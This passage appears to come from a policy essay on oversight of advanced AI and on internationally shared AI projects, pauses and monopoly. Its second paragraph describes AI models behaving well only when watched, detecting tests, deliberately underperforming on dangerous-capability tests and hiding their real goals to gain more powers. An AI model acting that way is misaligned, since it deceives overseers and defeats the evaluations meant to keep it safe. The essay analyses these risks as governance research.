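More reviewers will help only if the AI's behaviour shows signs of a problem. If each of five reviewers had an independent 30% chance of spotting a problem, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of them would. But if the records they all read didn't show the problem, five reviewers would be no more likely to find it than one.

An AI might also behave well only while overseers are watching. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model could seem safe enough to receive more powers by deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities or hiding its real goals.

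One objection to shared control is that an unsolved alignment problem is just as dangerous under international control. If nobody can tell whether a superintelligence is safe, a joint project could lose control of it just as a company could. On this view, a treaty that bans dangerous training should make no exception for a joint project. An exception would also make the ban harder to defend, because the members would be telling excluded countries that the work was too dangerous for them but acceptable for members.

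The best reply is that a monopoly could stop and wait, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose for their Consortium, but this supports monopoly more than shared control. Hadshar and MacAskill think a project's design affects its chance of becoming an autocracy more than its chance of building a misaligned AI. If they are right, having several members mostly protects against a leader who misuses the AI.

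Membership could still affect whether the project uses its power to pause. Including China would remove the most obvious reason to hurry, and the allies could refuse to approve the next stage. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses will probably be necessary, because engineers may be unable to produce convincing evidence that a very advanced model is safe before they train it. She doesn't know how long the necessary research would take, so members might have to agree to a pause without knowing when it would end.
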